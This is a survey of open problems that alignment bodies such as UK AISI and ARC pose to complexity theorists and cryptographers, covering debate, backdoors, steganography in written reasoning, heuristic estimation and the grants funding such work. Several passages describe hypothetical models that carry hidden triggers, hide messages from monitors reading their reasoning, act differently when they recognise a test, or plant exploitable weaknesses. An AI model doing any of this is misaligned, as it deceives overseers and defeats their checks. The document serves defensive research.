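# Open problems that alignment researchers have posed to complexity theorists and cryptographers

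## What theorists are being asked, and the concepts they need

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Most of it is experimental work in which researchers train a model, measure what it does and adjust the training. Since about 2022, several organisations have tried to involve complexity theorists and cryptographers by publishing open problems for them, and some have offered money for work on these problems. Complexity theorists study what a computer can solve, or check, with limited time and memory. Cryptographers design schemes that hold up against an opponent trying to break them.

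The problems concern debates between AI systems in front of a weaker judge, estimates of what a neural network will do, hidden behaviour in models, and watermarks that identify a model's output. Many of them appear in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a problem list from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, poses others. In 2026, members of AISI's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a group that applies learning theory to alignment, to found Resolution, a non-profit originally called Sequent. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with fellow cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to do so.

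### Why the posers want theory

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a UK AISI workshop, Scott Aaronson called recent progress in the field "almost entirely empirical". He said the fear is that ideas supported only by experiments will stop working once the system is a superintelligence. Any model that a reputable company releases will have given the right answers in testing, but its scores would be the same whether it will go on behaving that way or gave those answers because it recognised a test.

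RESI's founders argue that testing can find failures but cannot establish that a whole class of failures is absent. They compare AI safety to encryption, which was once a craft in which people built ciphers, broke them and patched them. Encryption became a science when researchers defined "secure" and built schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. The founders are betting that AI safety can become a science in the same way. The analogy is encouraging, but it is weakest on definitions, because nobody has yet defined "does what we want" as precisely as cryptographers have defined a secure cipher.

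In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI aimed for *asymptotic guarantees*, because experiments on current models may be too weak and full formal verification of a neural network may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process will meet a specification if it gets enough of some resource, such as training time, good human data or network capacity. It usually takes the form of a success rate of 1−ε for some small ε. If ε is one in a thousand and the system gives a million answers, about a thousand will be wrong. Standard learning theory treats these errors as randomly scattered, but a capable and malicious model might choose where they fall, which UK AISI names as the worst case for safety.

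Resolution acknowledges that this is far off. Guarantees of this kind exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Rather than try to prove them for neural networks, the organisation plans to prove them under assumptions about training, then push practice as close to those assumptions as it can. It also concedes that no theory non-profit has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. The case for theory is therefore that it serves as insurance, and OpenAI gave much the same reason when it paid into UK AISI's grant fund. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company wanted research that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

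There is also a practical reason to involve theorists. UK AISI's team breaks an alignment proposal into the claims a developer would have to defend, and many of the gaps are well-defined questions in an existing field. Researchers can work on most of these in parallel, and a theorist can take one on without accepting, or even knowing, the whole plan. In 2025 the team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. Resolution adds a more recent argument, that as AI systems do more of the research themselves, somebody has to tell real progress from apparent progress, and a proof filters out more mistakes than an experiment does.

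### Provers, oracles and debates

An *interactive proof* is a conversation between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little computing power who can toss coins in private. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. For example, one might be a hexagon and the other two separate triangles. The difference is easy to see with only six points, but for networks with many thousands, no known method is guaranteed to settle the question in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the network's size.

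The verifier can check the claim without such a method:

1. She tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks and keeps the result secret.
2. She shuffles the names of its points and sends the shuffled network to the prover.
3. She asks which of the two it came from.

If the networks differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same network under two sets of names, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and one round catches the false claim with probability 1/2. The verifier runs 20 rounds with fresh coins and accepts only if every answer is right. It then accepts a false claim with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Ten more rounds reduce that to about one in a billion.

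*Completeness* is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and in this example it holds with certainty. *Soundness* is the guarantee that a dishonest prover rarely gets a false claim accepted. Here the error is one in a million, however powerful the prover is. The error probabilities from each round can be multiplied only because each round uses an independent coin. UK AISI observes that human judges' biases, by contrast, are highly correlated across time and between judges, so asking twenty people may be little better than asking one.

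Interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. Theorists believe this class is far larger than what the verifier could solve alone. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team wanted to know whether a weak but trustworthy verifier could use theorems like this to force a powerful AI to tell the truth. One difficulty is that the theorem applies only to claims stated mathematically, and much of what people want from an AI system depends on human judgement.

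Theorists handle such judgement with an *oracle*, a black box that an algorithm can query but not look inside. Each query counts as one step. For example, a program might have to find the best of eight essays by asking a teacher which of two is better. A knockout tournament needs seven questions, and one can prove that seven suffice without knowing how the teacher judges, provided her preferences are consistent. A result *relativizes* if it stays true whatever oracle the computation can query. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Its proof rewrites each step of a computation as algebra, which is impossible for a step that consists of asking a teacher, and there are oracles for which the equality fails.

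*Debate* is a training game in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge. Each is rewarded for winning, and the designers hope that honesty is the winning strategy. It is one proposal for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge directly. Suppose one debater states the total of 1,024 invoices and the other disputes it. The first must give subtotals for the two halves. The second picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first splits that half again. After ten splits one invoice is left, and the judge has to check only that invoice and ten small additions instead of all 1,024 invoices.

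The scheme depends on the second debater being able to find the bad half. In an *obfuscated argument*, the flaw lies among subclaims so hard that nobody can locate it efficiently, so a dishonest debater can win. UK AISI's agenda gives this as a main reason to expect that simple forms of debate will not converge to honesty.

### Hardness, learning and hidden behaviour

Much of cryptography rests on *hardness assumptions*, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, and nobody has proved that there is none. Results built on such an assumption hold only if it is true, so theorists should always check which assumption a result uses. Aaronson notes that one of his own constructions,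 which uses RSA encryption, would not be secure against quantum computers. The best-known backdoor result, by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, relies on the hardness of other problems, including planted clique. In that problem, someone has secretly added links to a large random network of acquaintances so that all the members of one group know each other, and the task is to find the group.

A *pseudorandom function* is a keyed function whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key. For example, a function with a secret 128-bit key might turn each page number of a book into a 0 or a 1. The results look like coin tosses to an outsider, but the key holder can recompute every one and so recognise the sequence anywhere. Aaronson's watermark uses such a function to replace some of the randomness a language model uses to pick its words, so that only somebody with the key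 can detect the pattern.

A class of functions is *probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable* if a learner can, from random examples, find a rule that has small error with high probability. For efficient learning, the number of examples and the computing time must also be polynomial. Suppose an alarm sounds above some unknown temperature, and the learner sees random temperatures, each labelled "silent" or "alarm". It takes the highest silent temperature seen so far as the cutoff. This estimate is wrong on more than 5% of future cases only if no example fell in the 5% of cases just below the true cutoff. With 90 examples, the chance of this is 0.95^90, or just under 1%, so the error is at most 5% with 99% confidence.

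The calculation assumes that future temperatures come from the same source as the examples. Aaronson thinks alignment is largely about what happens when they do not, and theory has much less to offer in that case.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on a particular trigger input. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A backdoor might also be a safety device, such as the secret instruction Aaronson imagines, ROSEBUD456, which makes a rogue model shut down. Random testing is very unlikely to find either. There are 36^10, or about 3.7 million billion, strings of ten letters and digits, and a tester who tried a million a second would need over a century to go through them all. One problem on UK AISI's list is to find a natural class of functions that is *efficiently defendable*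 but not efficiently PAC learnable. In an efficiently defendable class, a polynomial-time defender can tell when a given input is a backdoor trigger.

A *heuristic argument* is a machine-checkable argument that supports an estimate without proving it. Suppose a system fails only when two internal faults coincide, and each fault occurs on one input in a thousand. If nothing links the faults, a natural estimate is that the system fails on one input in a million. If someone then shows that the faults have a common cause, the estimate goes up. Testing 10,000 random inputs would have about a 99% chance of finding no failure, which is why heuristic arguments interest ARC. ARC plans to estimate how often a model behaves catastrophically, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. There is still no general account of which heuristic arguments a machine should accept.

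### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- **2022:** Aaronson begins a two-year leave at OpenAI. Goldwasser and colleagues publish on undetectable backdoors, and Christiano and colleagues on heuristic arguments.
- **2023:** Brown-Cohen and colleagues publish doubly-efficient debate.
- **2024:** Christiano and colleagues publish on defence against backdoors.
- **2025:** Neyman publishes the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The British government releases UK AISI's research agenda on 6 May, as techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records. Brown-Cohen and colleagues publish prover-estimator debate. UK AISI opens the Alignment Project, its grant fund, on 30 July and closes the first round on 10 September. ARC turns to a new goal, outperforming random sampling.
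- **2026:** The Alignment Project announces its first grants on 20 February. Resolution launches, still as Sequent; Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, covers the launch on 15 June. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, grants Resolution $108 million, with $52 million more on conditions. ARC opens a public contest in estimation algorithms.

### Five status labels

Each problem in what follows carries one of five labels.

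| Label | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Somebody has proved or refuted the exact statement posed | A public proof or counterexample that the poser, independent experts or a proof-checking program have confirmed |
| Advanced | A result settles part of the problem or removes an obstacle to it | The result, and an account of the gap that remains |
| Reframed | The poser has replaced the question with a different one | A text in which the poser sets out the replacement |
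| Dropped | The poser has given the problem up | The poser's own statement, or removal of the problem from the poser's list |
| Open | None of the above | None; this is the default |

A negative answer can also solve a problem. For example, UK AISI suspects that one algorithm in the theory of debate must take exponential time, and it invites theorists to prove this or find a counterexample. Publishing an answer does not always settle a problem, however. Aaronson reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out technical issues in the 2022 backdoor paper, years after it appeared.

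To judge whether a result solves a problem or only advances it, one needs the problem's original wording. For example, Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out for which random neural networks a question of Paul Christiano's makes sense. This is an advance, but Aaronson says it does not answer the question.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a re-orientation in 2025 around a more concrete goal than before. This is good evidence that ARC reframed its programme, but it does not show that ARC withdrew any particular conjecture, and proving one would still solve the problem ARC posed.

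Neither silence about a problem nor the end of a funding call shows that anyone has dropped it. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI later said on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. This changes where theorists can apply for money, but not the mathematical questions. An unchanged web page is just as hard to interpret, because a list may go out of date simply because its editors have changed jobs. UK AISI's team promised in 2025 to keep its list of problems up to date, but several of its members have since left for Resolution.

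## The UK AI Security Institute's problem list and fund

UK AISI's list of open problems and its grant fund, the Alignment Project, both grew out of a method its alignment team described in May 2025.

### From a safety case to an open problem

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. UK AISI's team sketches the safety case that a developer relying on an alignment proposal would have to make, and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. It restates these as problems in fields such as complexity theory or game theory, then tries to fund researchers in those fields who have not worked on alignment.

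The purpose is to coordinate research, because one piece of alignment work is often useless without another. For example, a theoretical protocol achieves little until somebody finds an efficient way to run it. The team thought that researchers had trouble seeing these connections, and so were choosing problems that were elegant or easy to test and neglecting others that mattered more to the overall effort.

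The team's first sketch was for debate, and one problem that came out of it shows how the method works. A developer would have to argue that a system trained by debate will behave in use much as it did in training. That would be easier if someone could find, in advance, the situations in which the system might behave maliciously, a problem the team calls *eliciting bad contexts*. Because it is stated separately, researchers who study the inside of neural networks can work on it without having to understand a whole network, while debate theorists can assume it has a solution and continue their own work.

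The team chose honesty as its first target partly because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would hurt anyone, and could use it for alignment research without fearing sabotage, although it could still make mistakes. The team also thought honesty was more tractable than other parts of alignment, partly because it is "relatively easy to be precise about". This looks optimistic, since the same agenda lists a formal definition of honesty as an unsolved problem, and UK AISI offers only an "initial guess" at one on its later complexity page.

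One commenter on the agenda doubted that every gap can be turned into a well-defined problem before anyone starts work on it. The commenter gave the example of systematic human error. Every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person, so dealing with systematic error may be as large a problem as alignment itself. A member of the team suggested a narrower problem, which is to assume that human judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions and design a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer. The team member conceded that this is still a big assumption about people, though weaker than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

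The agenda ended with seven empirical and seven theoretical problems, many of which the team admitted were not yet concrete enough to work on. In one theoretical entry, the team promised only "crisp problems" about a debate protocol whose proof it had not yet published. By the time the fund opened at the end of July, that entry had become several problems that refer to particular theorems.

### What is on the two theory pages

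The fund's research agenda has a page for each discipline. The complexity page lists 34 numbered problems under nine headings. Ten are about debate, and nine of those refer to *prover-estimator debate*. In this 2025 version of debate, one AI system breaks a claim into subclaims and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, helped design it.

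Five problems concern the independence of evidence. Suppose an AI system supports a claim with ten reports that all rely on one faulty measurement. A judge who treats them as ten separate findings will be far too confident. The prover-estimator theorems assume that some evidence is independent, so a theorist has to define independence precisely and determine when real evidence meets the definition.

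Three of the problems concern *unexploitable search*. Thousands of different programs may satisfy a user's request, and a malicious model could pick one with a weakness that it can exploit later. UK AISI wants a method that forces the model to choose at random in the ways that matter. Requiring the solution's text to have a particular hash value (a short code computed from the text) doesn't work, because the model can keep the harmful solution and reword it until the hash matches.

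Another four problems concern prover-verifier games, in which a verifier learns to solve tasks by interacting with a prover. Three more concern networks in which researchers understand the overall plan but not the parts. UK AISI models such a network as a small circuit that calls *heuristic functions*, which stand for the parts that nobody understands. Two problems are about how to separate honesty from correctness, so that a debate could at least return a model's genuine best guess when no certain answer exists. Of the remaining problems, five concern backdoors and two concern heuristic arguments. Under the ninth heading, "moonshots", UK AISI lists no numbered problems and only asks for new approaches to building AI safely.

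Two of the most clearly defined problems on the page come from ARC. One is the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which formalises the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. The other is the question about efficiently defendable classes of functions. In May 2025, UK AISI spoke of "settling" the conjecture, which either a proof or a refutation would do, but on the complexity page it asks for a proof.

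The second page, UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, lists ten problems. Four are about *steganography*, hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this fails if the text carries a hidden message. UK AISI asks how much a model could hide in natural language, both in principle and in practice. The two amounts may differ a lot, because cryptographically strong steganography usually takes far more sequential steps of computation than a language model performs internally.

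The other six problems are about backdoors, and four of them repeat problems from the complexity page. One of the two new problems is whether further training removes a backdoor. The other is whether an attacker could plant undetectable backdoors in a wider range of networks. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 construction based on *learning with errors*, a standard hardness assumption, needs a network that uses the cosine function. A theorist who improved this attack would show how far a defender's difficulties extend beyond one specially built network.

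Neither page includes a problem about watermarks. UK AISI mentions watermarking only as a subject related to detecting steganography.

### What kind of answer each problem needs

The table sorts all 44 entries by the kind of answer they need first, using UK AISI's own numbering.

| Heading | Prove or refute a statement | Find a protocol or method | Find a definition | Test something empirically |
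|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 10 | – |
| Independence of evidence | – | 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Prover-verifier games | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | – | – |
| Small circuits | 2 | – | 1, 3 | – |
| Correctness and honesty | – | – | 1, 2 | – |
| Unexploitable search | – | 1, 3 | 2 | – |
| Backdoors (complexity page) | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 1 | – |
| Heuristic arguments | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Steganography | 1, 3 | 4 | – | 2 |
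| Backdoors (cryptography page) | 2, 5 | 4, 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total entries** | **13** | **15** | **12** | **4** |

Some entries could go in more than one column. For example, the sixth debate problem is to find theorems that turn fragile arguments in natural language into stable ones. It appears under definitions because proving such theorems first requires a mathematical model of these arguments.

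Without the four repeats, there are 40 different problems, and 11 of them call for a proof or refutation. Only about five of those 11 are definite enough that two experts would probably agree on what counts as an answer:

- whether the bound on the estimator's size in prover-estimator debate is the best possible;
- whether the prover in that protocol can manage with less accurate probabilities;
- whether an algorithm in the same theory must take exponential time;
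- the computational no-coincidence conjecture;
- whether there is a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

Theorists could disagree about which classes are "natural" even in the last of these. The other six are closer to topics than to precise problems. "When is defence against backdoors possible?" is a good question to build a research programme around, but nobody will be able to say they have solved it. A theorist who takes on one of these six has to first write an exact statement and persuade others that it is the right one.

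The numbering also doesn't show how much work there is. UK AISI notes that the first debate problem is really many problems, because each factor in the bound has a different cause. In the fourth, UK AISI raises the question about exponential time, but also asks for assumptions that would make a faster algorithm possible and whether the protocol uses the right definition of stability. Somebody could answer one of these questions without answering the others.

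The large share of debate problems reflects what the team had been working on. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI warns readers not to take the level of detail in an area as a sign of its importance. In the version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, it also says it deliberately chose areas the safety community underrates. The concentration on one protocol carries a risk for theorists. If somebody designs a better form of debate, a sharper bound for prover-estimator debate will lose much of its practical interest, though problems about backdoors or independent evidence would still matter.

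### The Alignment Project

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its own main funder.

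The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more of the projects UK AISI had already vetted and would not influence the selection.

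Two of the fund's expert advisers, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theoretical computer scientists. In her statement for UK AISI, Lincoln argued that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must hold up under optimisation pressure, meaning that training, or a capable model, will keep searching for weaknesses in it. Goldwasser's reason was that AI is an attractive target for attackers. The other advisers include the machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

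UK AISI chose the projects in two stages, which it describes in UK AISI's *How to apply*. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whether from a university, a company or a non-profit, or as an independent team. They had six weeks to send an expression of interest. UK AISI checked their eligibility and judged each proposal on five criteria:

1. relevance to the fund's aims;
2. feasibility within the proposed time and budget;
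3. innovation beyond incremental improvement;
4. actionability, meaning tangible outputs that somebody could use in applications, policy or safer AI systems;
5. the strength of the team and the case for its budget.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

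Some of these terms suit theory badly. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This works for projects with regular deliverables, but somebody trying to prove a lower bound may have nothing to report for a year and then finish the whole proof at once. A theorist could propose a sequence of special cases as milestones, or include a definition or survey that would be useful even if the main proof failed. The grants could also include computing credits and help from expert researchers, and a theorist may find the help more useful than the credits.

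According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The short first form eliminated most applicants. At most about one in eight reached the shortlist, and about 59% of those won a grant. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says the funded projects are in eight countries.

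UK AISI later reported that individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If 60 projects shared £27 million, the average was £450,000 per project. The exact totals are uncertain, because UK AISI now says "over £27 million" and "over 60 projects", while former members of the team give the fund's size as £30 million.

UK AISI also organised an invite-only conference in central London for 29–31 October 2025, when it was due to be assessing full proposals. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) advertised it to users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people new to the subject. He wrote that verification could protect the software that AI safety depends on and check mathematical safety results. When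 one user asked why complexity theory was relevant, Irving replied with links to the research agenda and its complexity page.

### Where the grants went

None of the three projects that UK AISI described when it announced the grants is in complexity theory or cryptography. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is designing and building a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components resemble a prover and a verifier, but the project is to build a system. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They are studying, among other things, how to use designers' ability to make an AI system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution,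 which might make the results of training easier to predict.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* announces two more awards, both involving faculty from its department of management science and engineering. In one project, Ben Van Roy will model mathematically how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. In the other, John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy will study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) won two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can tell when somebody is testing them.

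All six projects are relevant to alignment, and several are mathematical, but none attempts any of the definite problems listed above. Six out of 60 is too small a sample to show that theorists did badly, especially since UK AISI chose the first three as illustrations. OpenAI says the fund is designed to cover both complexity theory and cryptography. UK AISI named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields, but didn't say how many winners worked in each. It linked to a full list of awardees, which is worth checking before starting on a problem, since a funded team may already be working on it.

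### The second round and the team's departure

In March 2026, UK AISI said on its research priorities page that it expected to hold a second funding round that summer. By 13 August, it had replaced this with a notice that a second round in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expected to offer other academic grants and directed applicants to its grants page. In October 2026, the UK AISI home page featured two pieces of research and a partnership with Google DeepMind, but no call for proposals. This is only weak evidence that no call has opened, because the institute lists its grants on a separate page.

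UK AISI did not explain the change on the fund's page. One likely factor is that the people who had run the first round were leaving. Irving is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. Another cofounder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to his profile (*Alex Holness-Tofts*) at MATS, a research training programme. Resolution's founding team also includes Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post and became head of research at Timaeus.

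Resolution was called Sequent for its first two weeks. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, the founders then discovered that a friend had launched a formal verification company of the same name about a month earlier. Resolution was approaching 30 staff by August 2026 (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 445*). It aims to have 40 to 80 within two years of its launch. Its grant from Coefficient Giving is several times the size of the Alignment Project, but most of the money is for its own research. It has set aside only a small budget for work elsewhere, so it does not replace the Alignment Project for a theorist who wants to stay at a university.

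UK AISI still publishes the research agenda, but the two theory pages don't name an editor or give a revision date. UK AISI has not publicly handed the list over to Resolution. A theorist with a new result on prover-estimator debate would do well to write to both UK AISI and Resolution, because Irving knows what the protocol's designers wanted but no longer speaks for the institute that posed the problems. ARC is still the organisation to ask about the no-coincidence conjecture and the defendable class of functions.

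## Philanthropic calls, prizes and posts for theorists

UK AISI published a list of problems alongside its fund. Private funders have mostly named broad research areas and left applicants to find specific problems, or have paid a theorist to look for them. Most of the calls favour results tested on real neural networks, so a theorist who offers only a proof may not qualify.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals

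Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), and had substantially more available if enough good applications came in. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for a project of six months to two years, a new professor's lab or a new research organisation. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. The deadline was 15 April 2025, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for people who had been asked to revise and resubmit.

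The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight favourites and put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar. It warned that the choice of areas reflected what its grant evaluators knew about, and was not a ranking by importance. Only two areas are mainly theoretical. A theorist could find a question in several others, but would usually have to extract it from a description of experiments. The table gives the areas that suit theorists best, with conditions from Open Philanthropy's detailed guide (2025).

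| Area | Mark | What a theorist could work on | Condition or preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Estimating a probability too small to measure by random sampling | Preferably a setting where brute force can check the estimate |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Why trained networks generalise, and when they fail to | Claims must hold up in real networks |
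| Backdoors | Star | Hidden behaviour that resists removal, or ways to detect its trigger | The attacker has full access to the weights |
| Encoded reasoning | Star | How much a model can hide in its written reasoning | The hidden content must help the model do its task |
| Robust unlearning | None | What it means to remove a fact from a network | The fact must stay lost even if an attacker has the weights |
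| Toy models for interpretability | None | How understanding a network shortens proofs about it | The toy model must teach something new about networks |
| New moonshots | Dagger | An entirely new approach to aligning superintelligence | A strong research record and some real-world feedback |

White-box estimation is the best match. Open Philanthropy called it a favourite "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds", and based it on a problem that ARC researchers had already stated precisely. Open Philanthropy preferred test cases where brute force can establish the true answer. For example, if a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a billion random inputs would contain about a thousand failures, enough to measure the rate well. A researcher could then test whether a cleverer method can estimate that rate closely from only ten thousand inputs, which would probably contain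 no failures.

*Inductive biases* are the tendencies in training that make a network settle on one rule when several fit the data. Some of the projects Open Philanthropy suggested on this topic are ordinary learning theory, such as closing the gap between the weak guarantees theorists can prove about generalisation and the much stronger performance seen in practice. However, it thought experiments on today's language models were a more sensible way than mathematics to answer most questions. The exceptions were questions that experiments cannot settle alone, such as those that require an exhaustive search over inputs.

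For backdoors, Open Philanthropy gave priority to defences that recognise a trigger while the model is running, which is close to ARC's question about efficiently defendable functions. Open Philanthropy gave lower priority to telling a backdoored model from a clean one, because it considered this too difficult. Cryptographers' results on undetectable backdoors are mostly about this second task, so they are more useful for explaining its difficulty than as a response to the call. A cryptographer could still have applied to work on attacks, by building a language-model backdoor that survives safety training.

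The conditions on encoded reasoning are also narrower than the name suggests. A model might store one bit of an intermediate calculation by choosing whether to begin with "Sure" or "Alright". With ten such choices, it could store any number up to 1,023. This counts as encoded reasoning because the model uses the hidden bits to reach its answer. A model that writes a false explanation after it has already decided is also being unfaithful, but proposals to study only this behavior were ineligible.

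Unlearning may interest cryptographers, even though Open Philanthropy didn't star it. In Open Philanthropy's preferred test, a team of attackers gets the model's weights and some of the facts that the model is supposed to have forgotten, and tries to recover the rest. If they succeed, the facts were still in the network. This test resembles the games that cryptographers use to define a secure cipher, although the suggested projects all involve developing or testing practical methods.

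Open Philanthropy's call included debate mainly as a technique to stress-test, with experimenters playing a malicious AI. The call had no area for proving a debate protocol sound or for watermarks.

It is hard to trace which projects the call funded. A two-year, $412,500 grant to Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton would fit, though it may have come through another channel (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). The funder's preferences are clearer from an earlier call, in which Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, on subjects such as interpretability and better human feedback.

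### Paying for people

Funders have also hired theorists without fixing the problem in advance. OpenAI recruited Aaronson with interactive proofs in mind, but by his own account his best-known work from that period is his watermark for language models. His experience is a good argument for giving theorists freedom, though a funder who wants a particular question answered may not get an answer this way.

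Aaronson has a three-year grant to build a group at UT Austin. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, the grant is $1.65 million for several topics that combine AI safety and computational complexity theory. In late 2025, Aaronson was recruiting PhD students, as well as postdoctoral fellows for two-year posts starting in autumn 2026. He also asked alignment researchers to send him problems, because he wanted the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop". He said that after several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of separate problems.

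One of those problems came from Eric Neyman at ARC. It concerns how much a record of the training, in addition to the final weights, helps in explaining a trained network. In the abstract version, x stands for the training data and randomness, and an efficient function f turns x into a model f(x) of n bits. x is much longer, say n² bits. Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone. Neyman asks whether one can always efficiently compute a short digest of x, with length proportional to n, that makes the same properties easy to compute. If n is 1,000, the digest might have a few thousand bits, while x has a million.

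Aaronson has a possible counterexample. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a suitable fixed number b. Anyone who has x can easily do the same calculation with another number c in place of b. The remainder when x is divided by (p−1)(q−1) would be a short digest that works just as well, but nobody knows how to compute it without factoring N. This doesn't refute the idea outright, because it assumes that factoring is hard and nobody has ruled out some other digest.

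In late 2025, ARC was hiring visiting researchers for a shorter term of ten weeks and hoped to make full-time offers to those who fitted in. It wanted people with a strong background in mathematics, especially graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical computer science, machine learning theory or theoretical physics. Visitors join an existing research programme, so they have less freedom than a member of Aaronson's group but don't have to find their own problem.

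### ARC's 2022 prize

ARC ran its first large prize competition in January and February 2022, on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. For example, a model that monitors a power station may detect that a gauge is broken. If its trainers trust the gauge and reward answers that agree with it, the model may learn to report the false reading.

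The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a training strategy that works in the worst case. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that for every strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the model would give clearly bad answers despite knowing better. Such a situation might never arise in practice, but it was enough to show that the problem remained unsolved. Cryptographers treat ciphers in much the same way, but ARC had described its goal only roughly and in words, so people could disagree about whether a counterexample was fair.

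ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. In an early batch, it evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded a total of $274,000. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, which averaged about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards were for promising ideas and do not mean that anyone had solved the problem. ARC later offered a bounty on a much more precise question, about matrix completion.

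### Larger calls with broader aims

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closest to asking for guarantees. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only US universities and non-profit organisations could apply.

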